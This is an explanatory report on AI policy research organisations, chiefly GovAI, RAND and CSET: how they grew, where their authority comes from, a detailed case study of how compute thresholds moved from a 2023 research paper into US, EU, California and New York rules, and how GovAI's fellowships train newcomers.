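# AI policy research organisations: how they link academia, governments and AI developers

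## What AI policy research organisations are and how they grew

An AI policy research organisation is a body outside government and AI companies whose main work is research meant to inform decisions about AI. The term covers think tanks, independent non-profit institutes and some university centres. Their researchers work on questions such as which AI models a law should cover, what a company should test before it releases one, and which computer chips a country should let its firms sell abroad. Besides publishing, staff train newcomers, spend months on loan to ministries, comment on draft rules, advise the companies that build AI, and host meetings between experts from rival states.

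Ben Garfinkel, who directs the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) in London, makes the case for such organisations in GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026). He argues that people in government and industry have to make decisions about AI without basic facts, such as how much it currently raises productivity or whether it makes any form of terrorism meaningfully easier. They often know only some of the policies open to them, and their offices, especially in government, are short of people who understand AI. GovAI addresses the gaps in knowledge through research and the staff shortage through fellowships.

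### How they differ from neighbouring bodies

The sociologist Thomas Medvetz, in *Think Tanks as an Emergent Field*, called the think tank a "fuzzy, mutable, and contentious" concept, and AI policy institutes are no easier to define. To see what sets them apart, it helps to consider whom the organisations around them answer to.

Academics in a university department, such as Oxford's Department of Politics and International Relations, are judged by the standards of their discipline. They teach degree courses and build their careers through peer review, in which other specialists vet their papers. In *The Think Tank Scholar*, an On Think Tanks interview, Medvetz argued that such collective standards free academics to some extent from outside pressure, and that think tanks have no filter as powerful. The difference is one of degree. GovAI lists *Science* and *International Organization* among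 the journals that have published its researchers' work, but its staff can also publish a briefing in the fortnight before a consultation closes.

PauseAI, a campaign group, starts from a demand to halt the training of the most powerful models and organises protests to win support for it. Researchers at a policy institute are supposed to start from a question, but their papers usually end in recommendations, so outsiders can mistake them for campaigners. A lobbying firm such as Brownstein Hyatt Farber Schreck in Washington argues for the position of whichever client pays it. Research organisations also depend on funders, mostly philanthropic foundations, but a grant does not normally require them to take a particular position.

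The policy teams of AI developers (also called labs), the companies that train the most capable general AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are harder to tell apart from the institutes because they often employ the same people to work on the same questions. In 2021, for example, GovAI announced that its founder, Allan Dafoe, was head of DeepMind's Long-Term AI Strategy and Governance Team. Many developers have published a safety framework, a written policy stating which model capabilities would be dangerous and what the company will do when they appear. A developer's own staff write these frameworks and answer to its management, while GovAI's researchers comment on them from outside.

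An AI security institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models. The two most relevant to this report are Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Their staff are public servants, and their findings go to ministers as official advice, a status that no outside institute's papers have.

### Three families

The institutes differ from one another mostly in the question each began with.

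Risk-focused institutes began by focusing on severe or long-term harm from advanced AI. In this literature, long-term risk means the possibility that future AI systems cause catastrophic or irreversible harm, up to human extinction. These institutes include GovAI, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy in Washington and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in London. GovAI says its central focus is the threats that general-purpose AI may pose to security, both current threats and more extreme future ones, but it also studies other topics. The 28 papers and reports it lists for 2025 include a randomised trial of AI tools in legal work and a comparison of the cost of running a data centre in the United States and in the United Arab Emirates.

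Geopolitics-focused institutes began by studying national security and competition between states, and took up AI as another technology that shifts the balance of power. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS) and the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) are defence and foreign-policy think tanks in Washington, founded well before the current wave of AI. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, set up the Special Competitive Studies Project in 2021 to continue the work of a US government commission on AI and national security that he had chaired.

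Organisations focused on accountability began by studying how AI systems already affect people and how much power the firms behind them hold. Kate Crawford and Meredith Whittaker launched the AI Now Institute at New York University in November 2017, after a 2016 symposium with the White House science office on inequality, labour, ethics and healthcare. Crawford objected that engineers were treating AI in schools, hospitals and courts as a purely technical problem. In 2018 the institute proposed algorithmic impact assessments, under which a public agency that wants to use an AI system would disclose it and let outside experts examine its effects, much as a builder must submit an environmental assessment. By 2023 the institute focused mainly on the concentration of power in the technology industry. The Ada Lovelace Institute in London, which the Nuffield Foundation established in 2018, does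 comparable work in Britain.

Two large organisations belong to both the risk-focused and geopolitics-focused families. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) resembles a security think tank. It is part of the university's School of Foreign Service, its founding director Jason Matheny had run the research agency of the US intelligence services, and its analysts study competitiveness, skilled migration and the transfer of technology abroad. But its researchers also assess AI safety, and its largest early funder was Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a grant-maker with a strong interest in long-term risk. RAND grew out of research for the US Air Force after the Second World War and still works largely for the American government. Matheny became its president in 2022, and RAND has since added much work on catastrophic misuse of AI to its older defence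 research. Some individuals also work across the two families. Helen Toner, who heads CSET, sits on GovAI's board, and GovAI's director of policy and research is an adjunct fellow at CNAS.

### From Cambridge in 2012 to independence

The risk-focused organisations began in universities. In 2012 the philosopher Huw Price, the astronomer Martin Rees and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge. The centre studied AI alongside other risks, including engineered pathogens and damage to the biosphere. In 2015 it helped organise a conference in Puerto Rico that led to an open letter in which leading researchers called for work on making AI safe and beneficial. A sister centre devoted solely to AI followed in 2016. In 2018 the Cambridge researchers, with partners from technology companies and security think tanks, published *The Malicious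 Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a report on how attackers might use AI.

By its account, GovAI succeeded two earlier groups, one on the global politics of AI that started at Yale in 2016 and a Governance of AI Program that started at Oxford in 2017. Dafoe, then an associate professor at Oxford, founded GovAI in 2018 inside the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre on humanity's long-run prospects. The idea that AI would transform the world was speculative then. Garfinkel recalls in the 2025 report that the most impressive systems of 2016 were "more or less toys", programs that could beat people at Go and a few Atari games.

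CSET opened in Washington in January 2019 with about $55 million in funding, more than three times what GovAI has spent in its two latest years combined.

A job offer to Dafoe prompted GovAI to leave Oxford. GovAI explained in 2021 that the university would not let him combine a senior post at DeepMind with his Oxford appointment, on which GovAI's status as an Oxford centre depended. Other reasons were that a non-profit would have much less administration and that most of the group's members already worked at other universities, companies and think tanks. In a comment on the announcement, a reader asked how an institute co-led by a DeepMind employee could study the regulation of AI companies. The reply acknowledged that no rules were yet in place. It proposed that people with a clear conflict of interest step back from the decision concerned, and that neither industry, policy nor academia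 hold a majority on the board.

GovAI relaunched as a non-profit on 29 October 2021, with Garfinkel as acting director and Dafoe as an adviser with the title of president. The Centre for Effective Altruism provided fiscal sponsorship, which means that an established charity takes legal and financial responsibility for a young project. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good, and part of it gives priority to long-term risk from AI. GovAI did not finish separating from its last sponsor, Effective Ventures, until 2024. According to its *Annual Report 2024*, it set up its own American charity that year, with a British subsidiary and a formal board, and Dafoe left his board seat. Oxford closed the Future of Humanity Institute in the same year, so the 2021 relaunch had saved GovAI from having to find a new home at short notice.

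### Growth after ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and within a year governments were hiring in a field that had barely existed before. The British government held a summit on advanced AI at Bletchley Park in November 2023 and announced the testing body that became AISI. GovAI's *Annual Report 2023 + Q1 2024* (2024) calls the period the most consequential for AI governance so far.

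GovAI's accounts show what that meant for one institute.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Full-time staff at start of year | about 20 | about 30 |
| Full-time staff at end of year | 30 | 40 |
| Spending | $6.07 million | $11.9 million |
| Applications for its three-month fellowships | 9,700 | 18,000 |

Six more people were due to join in January 2026. The staff figures include visiting researchers on one-year posts. The core research team grew from 11 to 17 people during 2025.

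GovAI's spending almost doubled between 2024 and 2025, while its number of staff grew by a third. Part of the difference came from facilities and equipment, which rose from about a tenth of the budget to about a fifth, or from roughly $0.6 million to $2.4 million. This included the one-off cost of fitting out a new office in London, where GovAI moved from Oxford in April 2025. Staff costs stayed at about 60% of the total, so they almost doubled too, but they include the pay of short-term fellows, whose numbers more than doubled. The institute is growing quickly, though not quite as quickly as its spending. Its management plans to enlarge the research team by another 25 to 50% during 2026 and to open an office in Washington.

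Any total for the field in 2025–26 depends on how one counts organisations that also work on other subjects. RAND and CSIS have large staffs, but only some of those people work on AI. Among organisations that work only on AI, an institute of forty people is probably one of the larger ones. Applications for GovAI's fellowships, which are a measure of demand from newcomers, rose more than fourteenfold from 670 in 2023 to 9,700 in 2024. They reached 18,000 in 2025, but GovAI ran three rounds that year and two in 2024, so applications per round rose from about 4,850 to 6,000. Former fellows' destinations in 2025 give some idea of the field's range, and include the Foundation for American Innovation, the Institute for Law and AI, AISI and two developers.

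### Where their authority comes from

None of these institutes can make rules or compel a company to do anything. Long before anyone was regulating AI, scholars of expertise studied why ministers and executives listen to such organisations, and two of their answers are useful.

In *Introduction*, the opening essay of a special issue of *International Organization*, the political scientist Peter Haas (1992) defined an epistemic community as a network of professionals with recognised expertise in a domain and an authoritative claim to policy-relevant knowledge in that domain. Its members may come from different disciplines, but they share values that give them a reason to act, beliefs about what causes a problem and which policies would change it, standards for judging whether knowledge is sound, and a policy project.

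Haas's mechanism begins when officials face a problem they do not understand, such as the thinning of the ozone layer. Often they ask for help only after a crisis or shock disrupts their habits, and experts can produce that shock themselves with a report that reaches the news. Officials then need someone to interpret how a process works and what will probably follow if they act, rather than raw data or a guess about another state's intentions. The experts who supply this interpretation come to shape what a government thinks its interests are. Their influence lasts if members of the network win posts inside national administrations and international secretariats, because their way of seeing the problem then becomes part of the routine.

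A report that Luca Righetti wrote at GovAI in December 2025 illustrates how researchers in this field interpret test results for governments. Developers test whether their models could help someone make a biological weapon, but ministers cannot judge the size of the risk from a test score alone. Righetti built a simple model to translate test results into estimates of risk. In one scenario, AI raised the share of science and engineering graduates who could synthesise a pathogen as complex as influenza by 10 percentage points, and also helped them plan an attack. He estimated that the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker might then rise from 0.15% to 1.0%, or about 12,000 additional expected deaths a year. Six subject experts and five experienced forecasters reached similar median figures, with wide uncertainty. Such estimates give officials specific figures to dispute, where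 previously they had few.

If Haas is right, AI institutes should gain authority after a shock such as ChatGPT, gain more where their experts agree, and keep it where their people enter government. But he noted that politics tends to settle the matter when the evidence is ambiguous and experts split into factions. Earlier studies of scientists' effect on American policy had found only slight and passing influence. G. John Ikenberry, a contributor to the special issue, concluded from the economic settlement after the Second World War that experts could agree only on matters at some distance from political struggle, and AI policy is now close to that struggle.

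The whole field probably does not count as one epistemic community. The risk-focused institutes come fairly close to meeting Haas's four conditions, but a group that also included AI Now and CSIS would lack shared values and shared beliefs about causes, since AI Now worries about the power of American technology firms and CSIS about those firms' lead over China. The test may be too strict. Adler (1992), in the same special issue, found that the experts behind nuclear arms control were several factions with common ground against shared rivals, yet the treaty limiting missile defences grew out of their ideas. Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, objected that later researchers had applied the concept too narrowly, mostly to groups of scientists. Haas never set that limit, so a network of lawyers, economists and political scientists can qualify too.

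In *Think Tanks in America*, Medvetz starts from the institution rather than from knowledge. As LSE Review of Books' *Book Review* (2013) summarises it, think tanks occupy their own space where academia, politics, business and the media meet. They draw on academic credentials, political contacts, business funding and media audiences. Because they belong fully to none of these fields, they are not bound by the stricter rules of each. According to UC San Diego's *New book out by Professor Medvetz* (2012), he argues that this unsettling ambiguity is the key to the think tank's impact.

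An organisation that needs recognition from politicians, money from donors and attention from journalists cannot risk offending any of them for long. In a passage quoted in On Think Tanks' *Book Review* (2014), Medvetz concludes that these needs powerfully limit a think tank's capacity to question the unspoken premises of a debate or to recommend what its patrons would dislike. In his own summary, Medvetz (2012) wrote more bluntly that think-tank research tends towards a simplified and sometimes "pseudo-scientific" kind of knowledge. On this view, an AI institute gains authority by staying on good terms with academics, officials, funders and the press at once, so its agenda should drift towards whatever they currently want to hear about.

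GovAI's work on US policy offers a small test of Medvetz's and Haas's accounts. In 2024 its staff spent comparatively little time on US policy, and that work concerned export controls on chips and technical standards for managing AI risk. In 2025, when a new administration had an official AI Action Plan to carry out, they wrote about promoting exports, how the Department of Labor could meet the plan's requirement for better data on jobs, and the cost of data centres. This shift fits Medvetz's account. It could also fit Haas's, if new officials had new uncertainties and experts went where they could reduce them. The findings of the data-centre study slightly favour Haas. Its author, Amelia Michael, found that building in the Emirates costs about as much as building in the United States, so lower costs do not explain why American companies want to build there, though subsidies or hopes of other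 business might.

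## How a research proposal reaches law: the case of compute thresholds

A compute threshold is the amount of training computation above which a rule applies to an AI model. In July 2023 researchers suggested one in the appendix to a paper, as an option they were not ready to recommend. By the end of 2025 one US president had adopted a threshold and another had revoked it, and legislators in Brussels, California and New York had written thresholds into law. Dated documents record most of these steps, so the case shows in unusual detail what research organisations contribute to a rule.

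### Why regulators count computation

A government that wants to regulate only the most capable AI models has to specify which models those are, and it usually does so with a threshold. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom commissioned, defines a threshold as a simple decision rule that compares some quantity with a fixed value and puts whoever exceeds that value under more scrutiny. For AI, the quantity has mostly been training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that chips perform while training a model. The usual unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single addition or multiplication.

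Training compute is easy to estimate. A language model consists of parameters, which are numbers that the training process adjusts, and it learns from text cut into tokens, which are words or parts of words. For every token, each parameter takes part in about two operations when the model predicts what comes next, and in about four more when the training software works out how to correct the prediction. The total is therefore roughly 6 × parameters × tokens. For a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training text, that gives

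6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 operations.

The threshold is 10^25 in the European Union's rule and 10^26 in the American rules, so only the European rule would cover this model. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, from 2024, is about this size. A developer would need about 42 trillion tokens to reach 10^26 with the same number of parameters.

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) gave the main reasons for using compute as a trigger. It proposed regulating models that could have capabilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety, such as enabling a non-expert to make a biological weapon. But nobody could reliably tell before training whether a model would have them, and if regulators waited until it was finished, copies might already have spread. Developers do know their compute budget in advance, and it is a simple, objective number that correlates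 with the breadth and depth of a model's abilities. Because computation is expensive, a developer that exceeds a high threshold can probably also afford to comply.

### From an appendix to four rules

*Frontier AI Regulation* had 24 authors. The six lead authors included Markus Anderljung of GovAI, two people from OpenAI and one from Google DeepMind, and the full list also included staff of CNAS, Microsoft and a Washington law firm. According to a note in the paper, being listed as an author did not imply agreement with every claim. The authors called for safety standards, reporting requirements that would let regulators see what developers were doing, and ways to enforce the standards, possibly including licences. The figure of 10^26 appears only in an appendix on legal definitions, as an example of a possible threshold, and the authors wrote that they had no "definite recommendation".

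Two months later, on 19 September, a RAND researcher proposed the same figure to a US Senate subcommittee. Alstott (2023), in *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies*, made six proposals, including security requirements for developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. He described that amount as several times larger than any previous AI system had used. The U.S. Senate (2023) record of the hearing lists two other witnesses, from CSIS and CSET, so all three came from think tanks.

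President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, which gives a president powers over industry for national defence (Federal Register, 2023). It required developers of powerful models to tell the government about their training runs, their protections against model theft and the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to draw dangerous behaviour out of a model. Until the Commerce Department wrote its own definition, these duties applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences.

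Owners also had to report any computing cluster that could in theory perform 10^20 operations per second. At full speed, such a cluster would reach 10^26 operations in less than twelve days. Companies did not need a licence and could go ahead once they had filed their reports.

European negotiators agreed on the EU AI Act less than six weeks later, in December 2023. In June the European Parliament had proposed duties for all foundation models, large general models that other companies adapt to their own uses, with no compute threshold. The final Act has two tiers. Every provider of a general-purpose model has some duties, and the law presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk. As *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) sets out, the provider of such a model must also assess and reduce those risks and report serious incidents. A provider can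 contest the presumption, and the European Commission can designate a smaller model or change the threshold. The duties began to apply in August 2025, and a Code of Practice describes how companies can meet them.

Research continued while governments were legislating. In *Computing Power and the Governance of AI* (2024), Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim and colleagues argued that compute is well suited to regulation because regulators can detect it, measure it and deny access to it, and because only a few firms make the most advanced chips. Later that year, in a GovAI paper on training compute thresholds, Heim and Leonie Koessler argued that regulators should use a threshold only as a first filter to find models that deserve a closer look, then choose safeguards based on tests of the model itself.

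California enacted a compute threshold on its second attempt. In 2024 its legislature passed SB 1047, which covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of more than $100 million. Newsom vetoed the bill, objecting that it covered only the most expensive models when smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous, and commissioned the study that became the California report. In September 2025 he signed a lighter law, SB 53, which kept the 10^26 threshold but dropped the training cost and instead reserved the heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

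New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with another threshold of $100 million in computing costs. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December, along with a plan for an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services, the journalist Karen Rubin reported. She had agreed amendments with the legislature that brought the Act close to California's law, and the final version uses the same compute and revenue thresholds.

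| Rule | Compute line | What a developer above it must do | Status in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 (10^23 for biological data) | Report training, security measures and test results to the government | Revoked in January 2025 |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | Assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents | In force |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 | Report critical incidents within 15 days; if large, also publish a safety framework | In force since January 2026 |
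| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 | If large, publish a safety framework and report incidents within 72 hours | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

The White House has since moved from a compute threshold to a test of a model's capabilities. President Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025 and signed his own, Executive Order 14409, in June 2026. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that under the new order, security agencies run a classified test of a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks, and the result determines whether the model counts as a "covered frontier model". Companies may then choose to give the government 30 days of access before they share the model with other trusted partners. According to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026), an earlier outline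 had allowed 90 days, and the final text rules out any licensing or preclearance requirement.

A test of capabilities is closer to what Anderljung and colleagues originally wanted to regulate. They used compute because they knew of no way to predict capabilities before training. The new order avoids that problem by applying the test only once a model is finished, so it does not regulate the training run.

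The federal government may also challenge the state laws. Mollenkamp, in *White House holds back on national AI framework specifics*, reported that a December 2025 order directed federal agencies to sue states with "onerous" AI laws, after attempts to override those laws through Congress failed. For now, a developer that crosses a compute threshold has duties in Europe and California, and will soon have them in New York, but no longer has to report this to the federal government.

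### RAND and the 2023 executive order

In December 2023 Brendan Bordelon reported in Politico that RAND had played a key role in Biden's order. Senator Ted Cruz (2024), then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, summarised the article in a letter to RAND's president, Jason Matheny. By his account, Politico had reported that RAND's senior information scientist, the post Alstott held, and other RAND staff gave the White House "substantial" written drafts and were especially involved in section 4, which contains the reporting rules. Cruz added that, days before Biden signed the order, Matheny had acknowledged RAND's help with the drafting. A RAND spokesperson had replied that it provided initial recommendations for some of the provisions.

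The two accounts agree that RAND contributed to the order but differ over how much. Cruz was hostile to the order, which he treated as a plan to control speech. He linked RAND's role to its ties with AI companies and to a $10.5 million gift from Open Philanthropy, *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives*, made in the month of the order. In his letter, he demanded that RAND explain its role in detail and name everyone who had worked on the order. The drafts do not appear to be public.

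Cruz also claimed that the order captured all six proposals in Alstott's testimony. This is an exaggeration, which readers can check because both texts are public.

The order matches Alstott's proposals most closely on reporting. He wanted owners of large clusters to report them to the government, and the order required this. But he suggested a threshold of about 10,000 advanced chips, while the order's threshold of 10^20 operations per second corresponds to roughly 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, counting 16-bit operations. He also wanted cluster owners to check the identity of anyone running a very large computation, but the order called only for rules on foreign customers of American cloud companies.

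Alstott proposed that developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations be required to keep them secure and submit to an independent assessment, which he compared to the Federal Aviation Administration's review of rocket launches. Under his proposal, the government could have held back a model that failed. The order instead asked developers to describe their security measures and share their own test results. Its reporting section does not include the safe harbour he proposed, in which companies could share safety problems with one another and the government.

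The two remaining proposals concerned synthetic DNA. Alstott wanted sellers to vet their customers and to screen all requests for DNA longer than about 50 base pairs for dangerous sequences. Biden's order directed White House science officials to draw up a screening framework, and directed federal agencies that fund life-sciences research to require funding recipients to buy only from suppliers that followed it. On nearly every point, then, the order addressed the same subject as Alstott but adopted a weaker measure. This is roughly what one would expect if RAND had supplied early recommendations and officials had then weakened them, but it would also fit a White House that was already working on the same problems and consulted RAND along the way.

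Other documents show how well the people involved knew one another. Alstott told the senators that he had worked in the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy and the National Security Council before joining RAND. Matheny (2023) listed posts in the same two offices in his Senate testimony that March. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) reported on government files, released that year, which show that Matheny recruited Ben Buchanan of CSET to work on AI policy while working at the White House. The files concern hiring in 2021 and 2022, not compute thresholds. The newspaper noted that such ties do not prove that a think tank or its donors dictated anyone's views, and Buchanan said that he had answered only to the president and senior White House staff.

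### Four tests of influence

Institutes have reason to overstate their influence to impress funders, and their critics have reason to overstate it to raise an alarm. Readers can better judge such claims by asking whether the research came before the rule, whether the rule repeats the research's wording or numbers, whether the researchers had documented access to the people who wrote the rule, and whether the rule would have come anyway.

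The paper came early enough that it could have influenced the compute thresholds in both Biden's order and the EU AI Act. It appeared nearly four months before the order and five before the agreement on the Act. Alstott's testimony also preceded the order, but its influence is harder to judge. The White House had announced in July 2023 that it was preparing an order, so by September he may have been describing in public what RAND had already proposed in private, or ideas he had picked up from officials.

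The evidence from wording is mixed. The figure of 10^26 operations appears in the paper, the testimony and the order, which suggests influence, though there is another explanation. Outside estimates put GPT-4, then the leading model, at about 2 × 10^25 operations, so anyone looking for a round number just above existing systems would have reached 10^26 without reading the earlier texts. The order's other two thresholds, 10^23 operations for biological data and 10^20 per second for clusters, appear neither in Alstott's testimony nor in the paper's discussion of thresholds. The EU chose a different number.

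The overlap between the order and the state laws is much greater. SB 53 uses the same threshold as the order and repeats its phrase "integer or floating-point operations", although the order had been revoked eight months before Newsom signed the law. Legislators who need a definition tend to borrow one from an earlier government text, so whoever supplied the number in 2023 also influenced laws they had no part in drafting.

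RAND had access to the White House, since its spokesperson confirmed that it had made recommendations there. Outsiders cannot establish whether RAND supplied the threshold or worked on other parts of section 4. *Frontier AI Regulation* thanks Helen Toner of CSET and Paul Scharre of CNAS for comments, so the paper was known in Washington think tanks by the summer of 2023, but this is evidence only that it circulated, not that an official used it.

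The hardest question is whether the rule would have come anyway, and the case for influence is weakest here. Some reporting requirement was likely in any case, because ChatGPT had alarmed politicians and the leading companies had already made voluntary safety commitments to the White House. The idea of counting compute was also not exclusive to the think tanks. In May 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told senators that a compute threshold would be the easiest way to decide which models need a licence, though he preferred one based on capabilities. Two of his employees were among the paper's lead authors, so it is unclear even whose idea it was.

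Still, officials could have written such a rule without a compute threshold. The European Parliament's first draft had none, and Trump's officials chose a classified test three years later, though by then far better tests existed. At most, the evidence supports the claim that researchers affected the form of the rule. When officials wanted to single out the most powerful models quickly, they already had a measure with a worked-out justification and a number that the president could sign. There is documentation that RAND helped bring proposals to the White House, but none that it wrote the 10^26 threshold.

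### Objections, and how researchers revised the proposal

The main technical weakness was in the original paper. Developers keep finding more efficient ways to train models, so a given number of operations produces more capability each year. If the threshold stays fixed, dangerous models that need little compute to train will fall below it. Anderljung and colleagues suggested lowering the threshold over time using a formula based on efficiency gains, as measured by new models' scores on standard tests. None of the four rules includes such a formula. The EU leaves changes to the Commission, and California asks a state department to recommend updates every year.

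Meanwhile, developers keep using more compute to train their models, so more models cross the threshold whether or not they are dangerous. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate that the compute used to train the leading models has doubled about every six months, growing 350-million-fold over 13 years. A threshold meant for a handful of companies could eventually cover many.

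*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts how many released models will have crossed each compute threshold by the end of 2028. Iyngkarran Kumar did the work as a fellow at GovAI, where Sam Manning is a researcher. They started from the total computation available for AI. One detailed analysis put its growth at 3.4-fold a year, while the historical trend in training compute suggested 6.3-fold. They gave the lower figure three times the weight of the higher, which yields about 4.1-fold. They then assumed that developers would use 40% of the total to train models for release in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in the two years after that, with the rest going to experiments and to running finished models.

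In the last step, Kumar and Manning divided the training compute among models of different sizes, using data from 2017 to 2023. In 2023, about 90% of training compute went to models within a factor of ten of the largest, Google's Gemini Ultra, which took about 5 × 10^25 operations. That 90% came to 1.2 × 10^26 operations, enough for two models as large as Gemini Ultra or 24 models a tenth of its size. The number of models therefore depends heavily on how much of the year's training compute the largest run uses. They varied this share at random between simulations, up to a limit of half.

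| | Models above the line, April 2025 | Median forecast, end of 2028 | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 operations (EU) | about 30 | 165 | 103–306 |
| 10^26 operations (US states) | 2 | 81 | 45–148 |

The forecast implies that each year will add more models than the one before. The number that regulators have to supervise could be lower than the forecast, because some models will never reach the European or American market and the EU Act may not cover systems that only generate images or video. It could also be higher, because the data include only notable models and so miss many smaller ones, and companies that modify someone else's model may acquire duties of their own. Even so, an office staffed for thirty models in 2025 would probably have to deal with several times as many by 2028. GovAI listed the forecast in its report for 2025 as work meant to inform such regulation. This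 is a rare case of an institute measuring the side effects of a tool that its own staff had helped to popularise.

Kumar and Manning also examined a relative threshold, which moves with the technology. A rule covering every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far would capture a median of 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028, a steady workload that a regulator could plan for. But it would stop covering older models as competitors trained bigger ones, even though a model that can help someone make a pathogen would be no safer than before. A fixed or falling threshold follows the danger more closely. The better choice depends on whether a government worries more about a shortage of staff or about older models.

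The most serious objection is that the threshold does not count computation done after training. Developers have learned to improve a model's answers by letting it reason at length before it replies, or by having it make many attempts and keeping the best. Producing one token takes about two operations per parameter, so the 400-billion-parameter model from the earlier example uses about 8 × 10^11 operations per token. After producing 45 trillion tokens, it has used as much computation as its training did.

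*Beyond Training* (2026) compares the existing rules and finds that none of them imposes duties based on inference, the computation used to run a model. In its example, a capability that would take 10^26 training operations in a model that answers at once would take perhaps only 10^24 in one that reasons for longer. The figures are illustrative, but even a tenfold gap would move some models from above the American threshold to below it. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) cites a report that developers use about four times as much computation on inference as on training, and concludes that a measure of performance should include both.

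That would fix the measure but make it less appealing, because a developer can state its training compute before training starts, whereas the compute spent on a model's answers depends on who uses it and for what. GovAI published its own study in 2025 on how the shift towards inference may affect governance.

Developers can also deliberately stay under a threshold. *Beyond Training* describes four techniques that the researchers Pistillo and Villalobos identified. A developer can use more compute for inference, fine-tune a smaller existing model, reuse parts of other models, or enlarge a model it has already trained. Distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a large one, has a similar effect. A regulator would struggle to notice, because the thresholds rely on figures that developers report themselves, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* found no independent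 technical means of checking them in any of the jurisdictions it examined.

Some of the people behind the original proposal now criticise it. Sara Hooker, who co-wrote *Frontier AI Regulation* with 23 others, argued in a 2024 paper on the limits of compute thresholds that the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and changes quickly. Others still propose thresholds, but in modified form. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight research proposals for international agreements on AI, four of which specify thresholds. These four are much stricter than current law because they would ban training above a limit, which ranges from 10^24 to 10^27 operations. The strictest would also require licensing or monitoring from 10^22 operations and put a separate cap of 10^23 on post-training, the further training that turns a raw model into a finished product. The 400-billion-parameter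 model would reach that cap after about 42 billion tokens of additional training, less than 0.3% of the number used in its initial training.

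## Fellowships that train AI policy researchers

A training fellowship is a paid, fixed period of supervised research at an institute, meant to start a career in AI policy. Iyngkarran Kumar, for instance, was a fellow at GovAI when he forecast how many AI models would cross each compute threshold. GovAI's Seasonal Fellowship, the main example here, lasts three months. Training fellowships differ in purpose from placement fellowships such as Horizon and TechCongress, which put experts to work in government offices, and from the fellowships that some AI developers run.

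### From application to next job

GovAI's next London fellowship runs from 18 January to 9 April 2027, and applications closed on 12 July 2026. According to GovAI's *UK Winter Fellowship 2027, Research Track*, selection has three rounds. Everyone submits a written application, and GovAI asks some applicants to take an automated abstract reasoning test of about 20 minutes. Those who get through do a paid work test from home in August. Interviews and reference checks follow in September, and candidates hear the result in October. The reasoning test is a recent addition, since the summer 2025 round had only a written submission, a work test and an interview, according to GovAI's *Summer Fellowship 2025*. GovAI probably added it to cope with the number of applications.

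GovAI's selectors look for clear and even-handed research, useful expertise, and good judgement about which research questions are feasible and worth pursuing. They also look for "team fit", which includes openness to feedback and a serious interest in an AI governance career. Applicants do not need a degree, though GovAI expects the strongest to have done graduate study, research or relevant work.

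Fellows choose their own topics. They spend the first two weeks exploring the field, then settle on a proposal with a supervisor from GovAI's staff or wider network. Hamish Low, who had analysed technology companies in London, studied Britain's AI sovereignty and compute strategy. Calvin Duff, a British diplomat who had served in Hong Kong, studied how Chinese online media discuss Western essays on transformative AI. Both then took a second fellowship, at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), and their projects appear in IAPS's *2025 AI Policy Fellows* and *2026 AI Policy Fellows*.

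Fellows spend the remaining ten weeks on research and writing. They also attend weekly seminars, question invited experts, take skills workshops and comment on one another's drafts. They may produce a report, a white paper, a journal article, an op-ed or a blog post. Ten weeks is enough for a short report but tight for a journal article, so GovAI's research managers help each fellow decide what to aim for. Fellows receive £12,000 (£1,000 a week) plus travel to London. In summer 2025 the pay was £11,000.

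GovAI encourages fellows to discuss their next job with its staff and network during the fellowship. Think tanks and AI developers hired 2025 fellows, and GovAI says people from its programmes also went to the US Senate and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, that year.

### One-year posts and a part-time course

GovAI also offers longer posts to people who already know something about AI governance. GovAI's *Research Scholar* describes a one-year visiting position in London that pays £75,000 to £95,000, compared with an annual rate of £52,000 for three-month fellows. Scholars see a supervisor every week or two and have a second mentor. They don't have to spend the year on research papers. One past scholar launched an organisation for cross-border talks on AI governance, and others advised ministries on temporary postings. GovAI supported 15 scholars in 2025 and hopes to support 18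 to 20 in 2026. The contract is not renewable, but scholars can apply for longer research posts at GovAI, and three former scholars moved into one in 2025.

The part-time course is for people who want to keep their jobs. In 2025 it was a remote, twelve-week programme of guided reading, workshops and seminars. Sixteen people completed it, and GovAI reports that 90% of those who answered a survey would strongly recommend it. That figure is based on at most sixteen responses and doesn't measure the course's effect on participants' careers.

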